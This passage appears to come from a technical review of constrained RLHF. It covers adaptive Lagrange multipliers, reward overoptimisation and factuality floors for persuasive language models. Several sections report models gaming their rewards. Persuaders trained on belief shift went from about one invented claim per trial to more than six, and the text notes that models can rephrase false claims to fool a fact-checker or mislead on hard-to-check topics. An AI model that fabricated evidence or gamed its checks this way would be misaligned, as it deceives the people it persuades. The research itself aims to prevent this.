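*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed reuse of the method and applies it to models that take images as well as text. The researchers, some of whom had worked on the original, found training much less stable than with text alone and report that plain multiplier updates could make the model collapse. They therefore used the standard update with a cap on λ. The appendix still gives the older logarithmic update, but the capped version probably produced the published training curve, because λ eventually falls to zero there, which the logarithmic update doesn't allow.

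The untrained model exceeds the cost limit, and λ quickly rises to its cap and stays there while harmful responses become less likely. Then λ, reward and cost oscillate, with cost close to the limit. Finally, cost settles below the limit and λ declines to zero. If λ stays at zero, the limit no longer binds, perhaps because training has moved the model to a region where helpful answers are also safe.

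They also repeated the comparison of fixed and adaptive multipliers on Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B. With a fixed multiplier, results depended heavily on its value, and extreme values produced gibberish. With an adaptive multiplier, GPT-4o judged the trained model better than the original about 70% of the time on both helpfulness and safety, whatever the starting value. This supports the claim that the adaptive method needs less tuning of the initial λ, though the cap may matter more than the starting value because λ rises to it so quickly.

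A model trained to meet a limit on harm can be less safe than one trained only for safety. When the researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, another image-and-text model, for safety alone, it beat the original on safety in 96% of comparisons on their own test set. The constrained version beat the original on safety in only 58% of comparisons, but it also beat it on helpfulness in 77%.

Other researchers have reused the original reward and cost models in smaller tests. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, the adaptive phase started from a model already trained with a fixed multiplier of 2. It lasted 20 steps of 16 examples each and took less than an hour. The multiplier λ rose while the cost was above the threshold and fell once it was below. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same kind of constraint to a model with 70 million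 parameters, again with a cap on λ.

The multiplier responds as intended in several settings, but none of these runs repeats the three rounds with fresh human labels. The smaller tests use the original cost models, so they inherit any flaws in those models. Some researchers have moved away from the method. Huang and colleagues call this kind of training expensive and often unstable, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty.

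All three runs with a published account of how λ changed started from a model at or beyond its harm limit, whereas a persuasive model would usually start above its factuality floor.

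## Training runs with constraints against overoptimised reward models

In Safe RLHF, the multiplier limits harm but not the helpfulness reward. Other researchers have used multipliers to limit the reward itself, because a learned reward becomes a worse guide to quality as training optimises it further. Persuasion rewards probably share this weakness, and a factuality floor doesn't directly correct it.

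### How a reward stops tracking quality

Every reward model scores some responses too high, and training reinforces those along with the good ones. Early in training, most of the score's rise comes from better responses. Later, more of it comes from the reward model's mistakes, and real quality can fall while the score keeps rising. This is overoptimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it.

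Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model instead. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its labels, then optimised language models against the proxy and tracked the gold score. They tried reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, the kind of re-ranking that Hackenburg and colleagues applied to persuasive replies. The gold score followed a different curve under each method, but both curves had coefficients that changed smoothly with the proxy's size.

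### Proxy points for two rewards

Moskovitz and colleagues extended this work to a reward with two components. They trained GPT-2 to write the next utterance in human conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. The first component, METEOR, measures how closely the wording matches what the person actually said next, with credit for synonyms. The second is 1 if a classifier finds the same intent in both utterances, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

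Their gold standard was an average of six other text metrics, three for overlap with the real utterance and three for diversity. They chose these metrics to reveal overoptimisation. In the conference version, Moskovitz and colleagues add that they did not mean the average to emulate human ratings. The experiments can therefore show whether constraints help when reward and quality are known to diverge, but not whether people would prefer the resulting dialogue.

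They first trained GPT-2 on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. Quality rose and then fell both times. They call the reward's value at peak quality its proxy point.

A proxy point found this way can be wrong when the two rewards are correlated. Suppose quality is highest when both rewards equal 0.60, and falls with the squared distance from that point. Both rewards start at zero, and training on the first alone raises the second half as fast. Quality in that run peaks when the first reward is 0.72, because the second is then only 0.36 and its continued rise offsets some of the harm from pushing the first past 0.60. If training on the second alone likewise raises the first half as fast, the two runs give a target of 0.72 for each reward, which is too high.

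To allow for this, Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface that predicts quality from both rewards. The surface peaked at different reward values from the two separate proxy points, and training towards those values gave better results. The peak is an estimate, and none of the individual runs reached it. The main experiments used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

### Floors, targets and ceilings

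The table lists the methods they compared. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

| Method | Objective | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise a fixed weighted sum of the rewards | Limit on KL divergence |
| PPO-SAT | Bring both rewards close to their proxy points, with fixed weights | None |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the reference model | Each reward at or above its proxy point |
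| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the reference model | Each reward exactly at its proxy point |
| All-PPO | Maximise a fixed weighted sum of the rewards | Each reward at or below its proxy point, and a limit on KL divergence |

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO turn the usual problem around, with the rewards as constraints and closeness to the reference model as the objective. In ξ-PPO a multiplier can also be negative, which pushes a reward down when it is above its target.

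Even the PPO baseline has one adaptive weight, its KL coefficient. It behaves like a Lagrange multiplier, rising when the divergence exceeds a set limit and falling when it is below. This rule dates from 2019, so language model training used adaptive multipliers well before Safe RLHF, though only for the KL penalty.

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO produced the highest quality over five random seeds, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The comparison was reasonably fair to the methods with fixed weights, because Moskovitz and colleagues picked the best weights for PPO and PPO-SAT from 10 initial runs each, the same number they had used to find the proxy points.

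The constraints held approximately. ξ-PPO hit both targets. μ-PPO met both floors, but its intent score kept rising past the proxy point, which may explain its slightly lower final quality. Training on something else can keep raising a reward after it has met its floor.

All-PPO stayed below its ceilings on average, but had lower quality than the other two constrained methods. Moskovitz and colleagues blame unstable training and show a run in which the rewards and multipliers swing widely throughout. An individual model may therefore have exceeded its ceilings at times.

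A plausible cause of the instability is that All-PPO both maximises and caps the same reward. When the ceiling's multiplier equals the reward's weight, the two cancel, and only the KL term determines where the policy settles. The reward climbs if the multiplier is slightly smaller and falls if it is slightly larger. This resembles the game without curvature in ReLOAD, where the last iterate never converges.

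### Longer training and wrong thresholds

Fixed weights suit a particular length of training, because the rewards keep rising as long as training continues. To test this, Moskovitz and colleagues trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long with unchanged settings. ξ-PPO was more stable, as expected of a method that stops raising the rewards once they reach their targets. The test used only three seeds.

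They also moved the thresholds for ξ-PPO by 10% in each direction. With lower thresholds, quality rose faster at first, because the model reached its targets sooner and could return to staying close to the reference model, but it then levelled off below the quality reached with the original thresholds. Higher thresholds led to overoptimisation. A 10% change is fairly large here, since it raises the intent threshold from 0.48 to about 0.53, and the model probably couldn't meet both higher thresholds at once.

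These results are for a small, old model, and even its best versions wrote poor dialogue. In one sample, a doctor tells a patient with a sore throat that an examination is necessary. The patient written by the ξ-PPO model asks about the doctor's condition and whether there is any fever, instead of agreeing. The All-PPO version asks about the most important step of a quest.

### Bounded multipliers and what they cost

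Three choices helped to stabilise the multipliers. Two came up earlier: low momentum (0.1 in these runs), and measuring violations with the rewards that responses actually received instead of early value estimates. The third was to bound each multiplier. For N constraints with floors, the combined advantage is:

A = (N − Σ σ(μᵢ)) A₀ + Σ σ(μᵢ) Aᵢ

A₀ is the advantage for the main objective, Aᵢ the advantage for constraint i, and μᵢ the number that training adjusts. The sigmoid function σ(μ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ)) keeps each weight between 0 and 1. For exact targets, tanh replaces the sigmoid and allows weights from −1 to 1.

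With one constraint, the bound does not limit how strongly training can enforce the constraint, because the ratio of the two weights, σ(μ) / (1 − σ(μ)), equals exp(μ) and can be as large as necessary. The method then matches the version that divides the objective by 1 + λ.

With two constraints, the same formula limits the effective λ to 1 on a constraint the model keeps violating if it has long satisfied the other. The satisfied constraint's weight is near 0 and the violated one's is near 1, so the main objective has a weight of 2 − 1 = 1, the same as the violated constraint. With N constraints, of which the model violates only one, the limit is 1 / (N − 1), so each added constraint makes the others harder to enforce.

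This matters when a factuality floor is combined with another constraint, such as a limit on length. In the earlier example with three message types and β = 0.2, a floor of 0.80 needs a λ of about 1.58. If λ can't exceed 1, average accuracy never rises above about 0.74, however long the violation lasts. The developer could multiply the accuracy score and its floor by 10, which raises the limit on λ tenfold in the original units, or leave the accuracy multiplier unbounded.

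The sigmoid also makes weights slow to leave their extremes. The gradient for μ contains the factor σ(1 − σ), and converting a change in μ into a change in the weight multiplies by the same factor again, so the weight's speed depends on its square. For the same violation, a weight of 0.9 moves about 8 times more slowly than a weight of 0.5, and a weight of 0.99 about 640 times more slowly. A constraint can therefore keep a high weight long after the model has satisfied it. Low momentum helps but can't remove this slowness.

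### Searching for thresholds during training

Finding the proxy points took 10 training runs before the main run, or about 1.4 million steps in total. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find them within one run of 256,000 steps, using the Nelder–Mead method, which needs no gradients. With two thresholds, the method keeps three candidate pairs. They train the model to reach each pair in turn and measure its quality there. The method then replaces the worst pair, usually by trying a point on the opposite side of the other two.

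The search reached strong final quality at a fraction of the cost, though in one example it stopped at a local peak instead of the best one. It also needed some help:

- The initial pairs had to be close to the untrained model's scores, because random ones often proved impossible to meet.
- No pair could use more than an eighth of the training steps.
- The range of achievable pairs was small, so the initial candidates may already have included a good one.

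The search does not remove the need for a gold standard, since someone has to measure true quality at every pair.

### A later test with a larger model

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, reran ξ-PPO on Alpaca-7B with a single learned reward. The gold standard was a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 774 million and 2.7 billion. The researchers trained several times without a KL penalty, noted where the gold score began to fall each time, and used the most cautious of those points as the target.

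They also replaced tanh with clipping between −1 and 1. Their runs had few steps because the batches were large, and tanh kept the multiplier high for too long after the model had met its target. A clipped multiplier updates at full speed even near its bounds, so it can leave a bound as soon as the violation changes sign.

The constraint kept the proxy reward near its target, but the gold score kept changing. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimisation begins. They also found that training was unstable and that response length varied more unpredictably than with any other method they tested.

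Many policies can have the same average reward, and some are much better than others. In theory, the KL objective selects one of them, so the gold score should settle once training converges. The score kept moving, which suggests that training had not converged, and the erratic lengths fit that explanation.

Their own method tries to keep the policy to text on which the reward model is reliable. They also trained the reward model to predict the next token in its training data, and penalised any token to which it gave a probability below about 1 in 10,000. The evidence for this approach is fairly strong. They paired each response with one from the initial model and measured how often the proxy and gold models agreed on which was better. The two models agreed 72% to 76% of the time when the response had no such tokens, but only 58% to 62% of the time when it had any. Guessing would give 50%.

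The new method had the highest gold scores with all three proxies, but the researchers compared it with their own versions of rival methods and reported ξ-PPO's results only as curves. In a separate test, which did not include ξ-PPO, GPT-4o judged the answers instead of humans. Ordinary PPO's answers beat the initial model's 50.8% of the time halfway through training but only 46.8% at the end, although the reward had kept rising. The new method reached 61.5%.

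### A ceiling on the persuasion reward

None of these experiments involved persuasion, so applying their results to a factuality floor is an inference. The floor limits how inaccurate the model can become but not how far training pushes the persuasion reward, so a model could meet the floor throughout training and still learn arguments that persuade a simulated listener but not real people. To prevent this, developers have to make a separate design choice, such as setting a ceiling P on the average persuasion reward.

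With a floor on accuracy and a ceiling on persuasion, the best policy is proportional to:

π₀(y | x) · exp(((1 − ν) r(x, y) + λ a(x, y)) / β)

Here ν is the ceiling's multiplier. A positive ν weakens the persuasion reward, which has the same effect as increasing β to β / (1 − ν) and rescaling λ to match. In theory, a ceiling therefore automatically sets the strength of the KL penalty.

In the three-message example with β = 0.2 and a floor of 0.70, average persuasion is 0.66 and λ is 0.56. Suppose tests on people show that the persuasion score stops being reliable above 0.60. Capping average persuasion at 0.60 requires a ν of about 0.65, which is equivalent to raising β to 0.57. A model rewarded less for persuasion sends fewer exaggerated messages, so average accuracy rises to 0.74 and the floor no longer binds.

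An exact target, as in ξ-PPO, would be riskier than a ceiling. If the floor were 0.80, no mixture of the three message types could meet it at a persuasion of 0.60, because accuracy at that level is at most 0.77. The multipliers for the target and the floor would push the model in opposite directions and keep growing. A ceiling of 0.60 avoids this conflict because the model meets the floor at a persuasion of 0.52, where the ceiling is inactive.

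All-PPO's instability suggests implementing the ceiling by adjusting β rather than by adding a multiplier that cancels the persuasion reward. Developers could raise β when persuasion exceeds P and lower it, down to a set minimum, when persuasion is below P. This resembles the rule PPO uses for its KL coefficient, and the objective would never reward and punish persuasion at the same time.

P estimates the point where the persuasion score stops tracking actual persuasion, so choosing it requires tests on people. These tests should use models trained with the factuality floor, since training without it would change accuracy as well as persuasion and could make the estimate wrong. The floor itself doesn't need a search because it is a requirement.

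The number of participants needed looks manageable. If individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of 20 points, estimating the difference between two versions of a model with a standard error of 1 point takes about 800 people per version. Testing eight versions would take 6,400 people, less than a tenth of the participations in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. Developers who can run tests of that size could also skip the ceiling, save several versions during training and release the most persuasive one that meets the factuality floor.

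## Training runs that replace or steady the moving multiplier

Even with a ceiling on the persuasion reward, training still enforces accuracy through a single multiplier that follows an average and may never settle. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several ways to replace or steady this multiplier in constrained RLHF. They tested most of them on harmful responses, often with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, so applying the results to accuracy takes some inference.

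### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

A limit on average cost lets very safe answers offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

Their method, RePO, ignores costs below the limit:

maximise E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ E[max(0, C)]

In each batch, answers with a cost of 0 or less use only the helpfulness advantage, A_R. The others use the combined advantage (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ). After each batch, λ rises by α times the average of max(0, C), up to a cap, and it never falls. Peng and colleagues note that this λ is not a true Lagrange multiplier. The usual theory requires a policy that is strictly below the limit, but the average of max(0, C) can't go below zero.

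The same offsetting could occur with a persuader that is accurate on easy topics and inaccurate on hard ones. Suppose half of the prompts are on a hard topic, with the three message types from the earlier example (β = 0.2), and the other half are on an easy topic, where the facts favour the persuader. The cautious, firm and strong messages on the easy topic are as persuasive as those on the hard topic, but have accuracies of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92.

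A floor of 0.80 on the overall average requires a λ of only about 0.19. Accuracy is then 0.93 on the easy topic and 0.67 on the hard one, where 74% of messages are still exaggerated. RePO's penalty would apply to max(0, 0.80 − a), which is zero for every message except the exaggerated ones. In this example, each increase of 1 in λ divides the odds of an exaggerated message by e. The share of exaggerated messages on the hard topic falls from 79% without a penalty to 15% at λ = 3 and 2% at λ = 5, while the easy topic doesn't change.

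Whether offsetting is a fault depends on what the constraint measures. *LACONIC* (2026) uses an adaptive multiplier to limit the average length of a model's responses, so that hard problems can use more tokens than easy ones. An average constraint on accuracy gives the model the same freedom, which lets it mislead people on the topics where they may be least able to check its claims.

RePO has a drawback when accuracy scores are noisy. Random errors mostly cancel in a plain average, but max(0, F − a) counts only scores below the floor, so high scores can't offset low ones. If every message has a true accuracy of 0.85 and the fact-checker's error has a standard deviation of 0.10, the average measured shortfall from a floor of 0.80 is about 0.02. λ would therefore rise until it reached its cap, even though every message meets the floor.

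The table shows the main results. Stepwise alignment trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other, and a fixed coefficient sets the balance between them. Both safety columns give the share of responses judged safe, but the cost model and GPT-4 judged responses to different sets of prompts.

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
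|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | Stepwise alignment | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Stepwise alignment | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
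| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was well below zero, yet 23% of its responses broke the limit. In a separate test, Peng and colleagues started from a model that met the limit on average but gave unsafe answers almost half the time. Training with the average constraint did not make it safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

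The comparison with Safe RLHF doesn't isolate the effect of the max(0, C) term, though the paper treats it as if it does. The rule for λ also changed, from one that lets it rise and fall to one that only lets it rise, so a larger penalty could explain some of the gain. For Alpaca-7B, the baseline was a model the Safe RLHF team had already released, not a new run under the same conditions. The cost model used to judge safety was also used in training, so the GPT-4 column is better evidence.

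### Why a fixed coefficient solves only half of the problem

The Lagrangian problem has two halves. The inner half finds the best policy for a given λ, and the outer half finds the λ at which that policy meets the constraint. Training with a fixed coefficient does only the first. For a factuality floor, the objective is then:

E[r] + λE[a] − λF − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

With λ fixed, λF is a constant, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The developer could change F from 0.50 to 0.95 and training would produce the same model.

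*Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows these steps for a method that shortens a model's reasoning. It writes out the constrained problem, then fixes λ as a hyperparameter, which leaves the limit as a constant. Such a derivation explains the form of the reward but doesn't make the trained model stay within the limit.

The results for stepwise alignment show the practical consequence. On Alpaca-7B, the method brought the average cost down to −8.32. On Llama 3.2 3B the average cost was 4.12, above the limit of 0, and nothing in training would have raised the coefficient in response. (Peng and colleagues ran this test of a rival method, and more tuning might have fixed it.)

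### A fixed penalty that acts only during violation

A fixed coefficient can enforce a limit if it applies only when the model breaks the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (October 2025) maximises

E[R] − λ max(0, E[C] − d)

where d is the limit on average cost. Unlike RePO, it takes the average first and then ignores any surplus, so safe answers can still offset unsafe ones. It aims to remove the instability of a moving multiplier.

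In the idealised problem, any penalty weight λ above the best Lagrange multiplier λ* gives exactly the right policy. Falling short of a factuality floor by a small amount s raises persuasion minus the KL penalty by at most λ*s, but adds a shortfall penalty of λs, so it lowers the total when λ is larger than λ*. In the three-message example with a floor of 0.80, every weight above 1.58 leads to the same policy, whereas an ordinary weighted sum would need a weight of almost exactly 1.58.

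The paper proves a weaker result that doesn't require knowing λ*. If rewards are bounded by R_max and λ is at least R_max / ε, the best policy for the penalised objective exceeds the limit by at most ε and is at least as helpful as the best policy that obeys it. For a persuasion reward between 0 and 1, using this result to guarantee an excess of at most 0.01 requires a λ of at least 100. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact optimum, which is unrealistic for a neural network. In the experiments, the researchers chose a moderate λ by trying several values, so the guarantee doesn't cover the model they trained.

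During training, the penalty switches on and off. In the earlier run where accuracy starts at 0.90 and the floor is 0.80, a weight that switches on below the floor gives:

| Penalty weight | Accuracy later in training |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Settles at 0.70 |
| 0.4 | Between 0.79 and 0.81 |
| 1 | Between 0.78 and 0.88 |

A penalty weight below the best λ of 0.20 fails to enforce the floor, and a large one makes the model more accurate than the floor requires. A weight between these extremes works better than the adaptive multiplier, under which accuracy dropped to 0.72. The full penalty applies at the first violation, before any shortfall has accumulated.

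*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* updates the multiplier several times for each policy update, within a fixed range. With enough of these updates, λ reaches the top of its range whenever the model is over the limit and zero whenever it is under, which is nearly the same rule as the switching penalty. The paper's convergence theorem for this method assumes that the objective is strongly concave in the multiplier, but a Lagrangian is only linear in it.

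*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also replaces the cost model. A cost model trained on comparisons has to rank one of two harmless answers as worse, which can lead it to score a safe answer as unsafe. With k answers to a prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. The paper instead uses a classifier trained on 2,500 prompt–response pairs labelled safe or unsafe. Of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF model, the original cost model classified 94 as safe and the new one classified 786 as safe. Human experts agreed on 714 of those 786.

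People then compared the new model's answers with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts. The new model won 54% of comparisons on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness, counting ties as half a win. On 120 prompts written to defeat the safeguards, the new cost model rated 106 of the new model's answers safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. Because the penalty and the cost model changed together, the better cost model alone might explain the gains.

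The flaw in comparison-based costs matters less for factuality because the share of supported claims is already an absolute score. A developer who used that score directly would not need a ranking model.

### Optimistic updates on a language model

Li and colleagues (February 2026) keep the moving multiplier and try to stop it from oscillating. Like ReLOAD, their method bases each update on a prediction of the next one, and its guarantee covers the final policy instead of an average over training.

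The first of their two results applies when training can produce any distribution over responses. The distance from the best policy and multiplier then has an upper limit that shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Besides suitable step sizes, this requires that:

- some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare
- all scores are bounded
- the reference model gives every possible response at least some minimum probability

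An accuracy score easily meets the second condition. The third holds in principle, but the minimum is extremely small for long text. A 200-token response has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰ even if each token has a probability of 0.5.

For neural networks, the second result also assumes that the network itself can satisfy the constraints by some margin, that small changes to its weights cause limited changes in log-probabilities, and that the error in each policy update stays below a fixed bound. The minimum probability also affects how close the final policy is guaranteed to get to the best policy.

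Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a choice between two actions. The rewarded action may have a probability of at most 0.3, which is also its probability under the reference model, and β is 0.05. With step sizes of 0.6, optimistic updates converge but ordinary updates do not. This failure follows from the earlier rule that updates diverge when α exceeds β divided by the variance. The variance here is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the limit for α is about 0.24. A smaller multiplier step would probably have fixed this example without optimistic updates.

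They also trained Alpaca-7B with the original Safe RLHF reward and cost models. They set the multiplier step size to 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, to make ordinary updates unstable. The optimistic version met the safety limit and ended with higher scores for both helpfulness and safety. The results appear only as plots, for one choice of step sizes, so they don't show whether optimistic updates beat a well-tuned ordinary run.

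The test also departs from the theory, which makes both updates optimistic. As described, the language-model run uses a standard PPO update for the policy and applies the correction only to λ. Moskovitz and colleagues proved that correcting one side isn't always enough. It may be enough here because the KL penalty adds damping, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

### Allowing for uncertain estimates

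The methods so far treat the measured average as if it were the true one. HC-RLHF (2025) instead requires high confidence that the trained model meets the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as replacing the constraint on the average with a probabilistic guarantee from the Seldonian framework. In that framework, the developer chooses a small probability δ, and the chance that the algorithm returns a solution that breaks the constraint must be at most δ. The algorithm may return no solution when the data can't support one.

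A developer could apply this idea to a factuality floor by testing the finished model on new prompts and accepting it only if a lower confidence bound on its average accuracy is above F. In the three-message example, individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.13. With 1,000 test responses and δ at 5%, the margin is 1.645 × 0.13 / √1000, or about 0.007, so the model would need a measured accuracy of 0.807 to pass a floor of 0.80. With 64 responses, it would need 0.827. To pass most of the time, the model's true average accuracy has to be somewhat higher than the required score, which makes the model slightly less persuasive.

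The confidence level applies to a single test. If a developer tests eight checkpoints at 5% each and releases any that passes, the chance of accepting one below the floor could be as high as 40%. Dividing δ by eight limits that chance to 5% and raises the margin to about 0.010 with 1,000 responses.

Such a guarantee covers only sampling error, not bias in the fact-checker. The test also can't detect poor accuracy on a hard topic when good accuracy on an easy one offsets it, unless the developer tests each topic separately, which requires more test responses.

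### Avoiding repeated training

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and two approaches from 2024 avoided it. Both build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses without a reward model or fresh samples. DPO inverts the formula for the best policy to write the reward as β log(π / π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so the model can be trained on preferences with ordinary supervised learning.

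Constrained DPO adds a multiplier to DPO. Li and colleagues group it with Safe RLHF because it takes a limited number of policy steps between multiplier updates and has no guarantee for the final policy. Stepwise alignment has no moving multiplier, so the developer has to find the coefficient.

A fixed set of preference pairs is a particular problem when training for persuasion. As the model becomes more persuasive, it may invent kinds of evidence that appear in none of the pairs, so the training data would not discourage them. The developer would have to collect and fact-check new responses from time to time, which would offset part of the saving.

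Chittepu and colleagues (July 2026) go further and leave the model's weights unchanged. Their method, LARA, has three steps:

1. The frozen model writes several responses to each of a small set of calibration prompts.
2. A search finds the λ at which the best policy would just meet the cost limit. Expected cost can only fall as λ rises, so halving the search range repeatedly is enough.
3. When the model is in use, it writes several candidates and returns the one with the highest r − λc, where r is the reward and c the cost.

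This method develops the idea of adding a floor to re-ranking, and it solves both parts of the Lagrangian problem. Changing the limit requires a new search instead of a new training run.

In tests on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, the calibrated λ was close to the smallest value at which the re-ranked responses met the limit. Higher values reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. With Llama, re-ranking did about as well as a DPO-based safety method when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, but Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and safety under both evaluations.

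GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues found that its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for separate learned models. They suggest that it merges the two into a general impression of quality. A test of persuasion under a factuality floor should therefore use separate judges for persuasiveness and factuality.

They prove that the estimated λ approaches the right value as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. The proof assumes bounded scores, a single best λ inside the search range, and enough variation in cost throughout that range. But the error bound contains exponentials of the scores divided by β. With scores between 0 and 1, a search range up to λ = 2 and β at 0.2, one term is around 10²⁶ before division by the square root of the number of responses per prompt. The bound shows that more data helps, but it is too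 large for a developer to use to estimate how much data is enough.

The calibration also assumes the ideal policy, which best-of-n only approximates. In the three-message example, λ = 1.58 gives the ideal policy an accuracy of 0.80. At the same λ, choosing the best of n candidates gives an accuracy of 0.78 for n = 2, 0.80 for n = 4 and 0.85 for n = 12. Developers can avoid this error by searching for λ with the re-ranker and number of candidates they plan to use.

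### Constrained GRPO

Much recent reinforcement learning on language models uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each relative to the others, so it does not need a separate network to estimate future reward. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) combines GRPO with the usual multiplier update, and *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies the combination to language-model agents that make clinical decisions.

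GRPO usually subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation. With two scores, the order of operations matters. *GPAgentBench-2K* standardises each component first and then combines them using the current multipliers. For persuasion and accuracy, this would give:

A = (r − r̄) / s_r + λ (a − ā) / s_a

where r̄ and ā are the group averages and s_r and s_a the standard deviations. In the original units, the weight on accuracy is now λs_r / s_a, which differs between prompts. Suppose λ is 1 and s_r is 0.10 everywhere. On an easy topic where accuracy hardly varies (s_a = 0.01), the weight is 10. On a hard topic where it varies a lot (s_a = 0.15), the weight is 0.67. Accuracy then counts for least where false claims are the greatest problem.

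Combining the scores first and then standardising r + λa keeps the weight of accuracy relative to persuasion at λ for every prompt, although the size of the update still varies between prompts. This consistent weighting makes it the safer choice for a factuality floor.

*AP-GRPO* (2026), a method for reconstructing the speech of people with speech disorders, also standardises its reward and its constraint separately. Its main reward includes the logarithm of the constrained quantity, so training keeps pushing that quantity up even when the model has met the constraint and the multiplier is zero. Adding log a to the persuasion reward would likewise put some pressure towards accuracy on a persuader from the first step, even if it starts above its floor. It would also reduce persuasion somewhat, even when the floor doesn't bind. The paper proves that its updates approximate the constrained problem,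 up to errors from sampling, clipping and imperfect policy optimisation. The proof covers the direction of each update and doesn't guarantee that the final model meets the constraint.

### Factuality as the constraint

An arXiv search in October 2026 for methods that use factuality as a constraint found no run that trains a text generator under an adaptive multiplier on its own accuracy. One search is not enough to conclude that none exists. Two methods come close in different ways.

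*Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* uses the adaptive multiplier, but on a detector of false statements. Its constraints limit how much the detector's verdict may change when someone rewords a statement.

A detector that gives the same verdict however a claim is worded could indirectly help enforce a factuality floor. If the verdict depends on wording, a persuasive model can raise its accuracy score by rephrasing false claims instead of dropping them, and persuasion training would reward it for learning how. A consistent detector makes that harder, but it can still be wrong about every version of a claim.

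Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, penalise factual errors with fixed weights. They train a small retriever to pick examples for a frozen language model's prompt, so that the model gives a new answer to one question, such as which iPhone is the latest. The reward is 1 if the model gives the new answer. One penalty applies if the model fails on a rewording of the question, and another if it gets a neighbouring fact wrong.

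An earlier method rewarded only the new answer, and its retriever learned to leave out the examples that protected neighbouring facts. Persuasion training raises a similar worry, because a reward for changing one belief gives the model no reason to keep its other claims true. In experiments using five random seeds, the share of neighbouring facts that Llama 3.2 3B kept correct rose from 41.0% to 63.4% with the penalties. Success with the new answer rose from 87.1% to 91.1%, while consistency across rewordings fell from 79.1% to 77.7%.

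The result is encouraging because protecting facts didn't reduce success at the main task. But the penalties may not fully explain the result, because the new retriever could also choose from more kinds of examples than the old one. Wang and colleagues say that their fixed weights "do not solve a constrained program". Those weights produced a retention rate of 63.4%, but the training didn't target that rate or any other.

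## Persuasion training against simulated listeners with a penalty on fabrication

Wei and colleagues applied the same kind of fixed penalty to models learning to persuade. They trained small language models to argue for conviction in old criminal trials, first rewarding only belief shift and then also penalizing misaligned strategies such as inventing evidence. Models trained without the penalty went from about one fabricated claim per trial to more than six. The penalized models used less than half as many misaligned strategies as before, but became only moderately more persuasive.

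### Trials with a fixed list of evidence

The trials took place at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) split each trial transcript into items of evidence, such as one witness's statement, to make a dataset. A language model annotated the items, and crowdworkers largely agreed with its annotations. Wei and colleagues used 1,121 trials for training and 100 for testing.

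In this task, the fact-checker only has to compare each claim with a short list, and any specific fact that matches no item on the list is a fabrication. In most persuasion tasks, a model can use any fact, so the fact-checker has to search for evidence.

The persuader, a Qwen3 model (from Alibaba) with 4 or 8 billion parameters, plays the prosecutor and sees the whole list, including items that help the defendant. It sends three messages to a simulated juror, a larger model (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) that doesn't see the list. After each message, the juror reports the probability that the defendant is guilty. A neutral juror starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1.

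The persuaders trained with GRPO for 100 steps, with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and this reward:

r = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score

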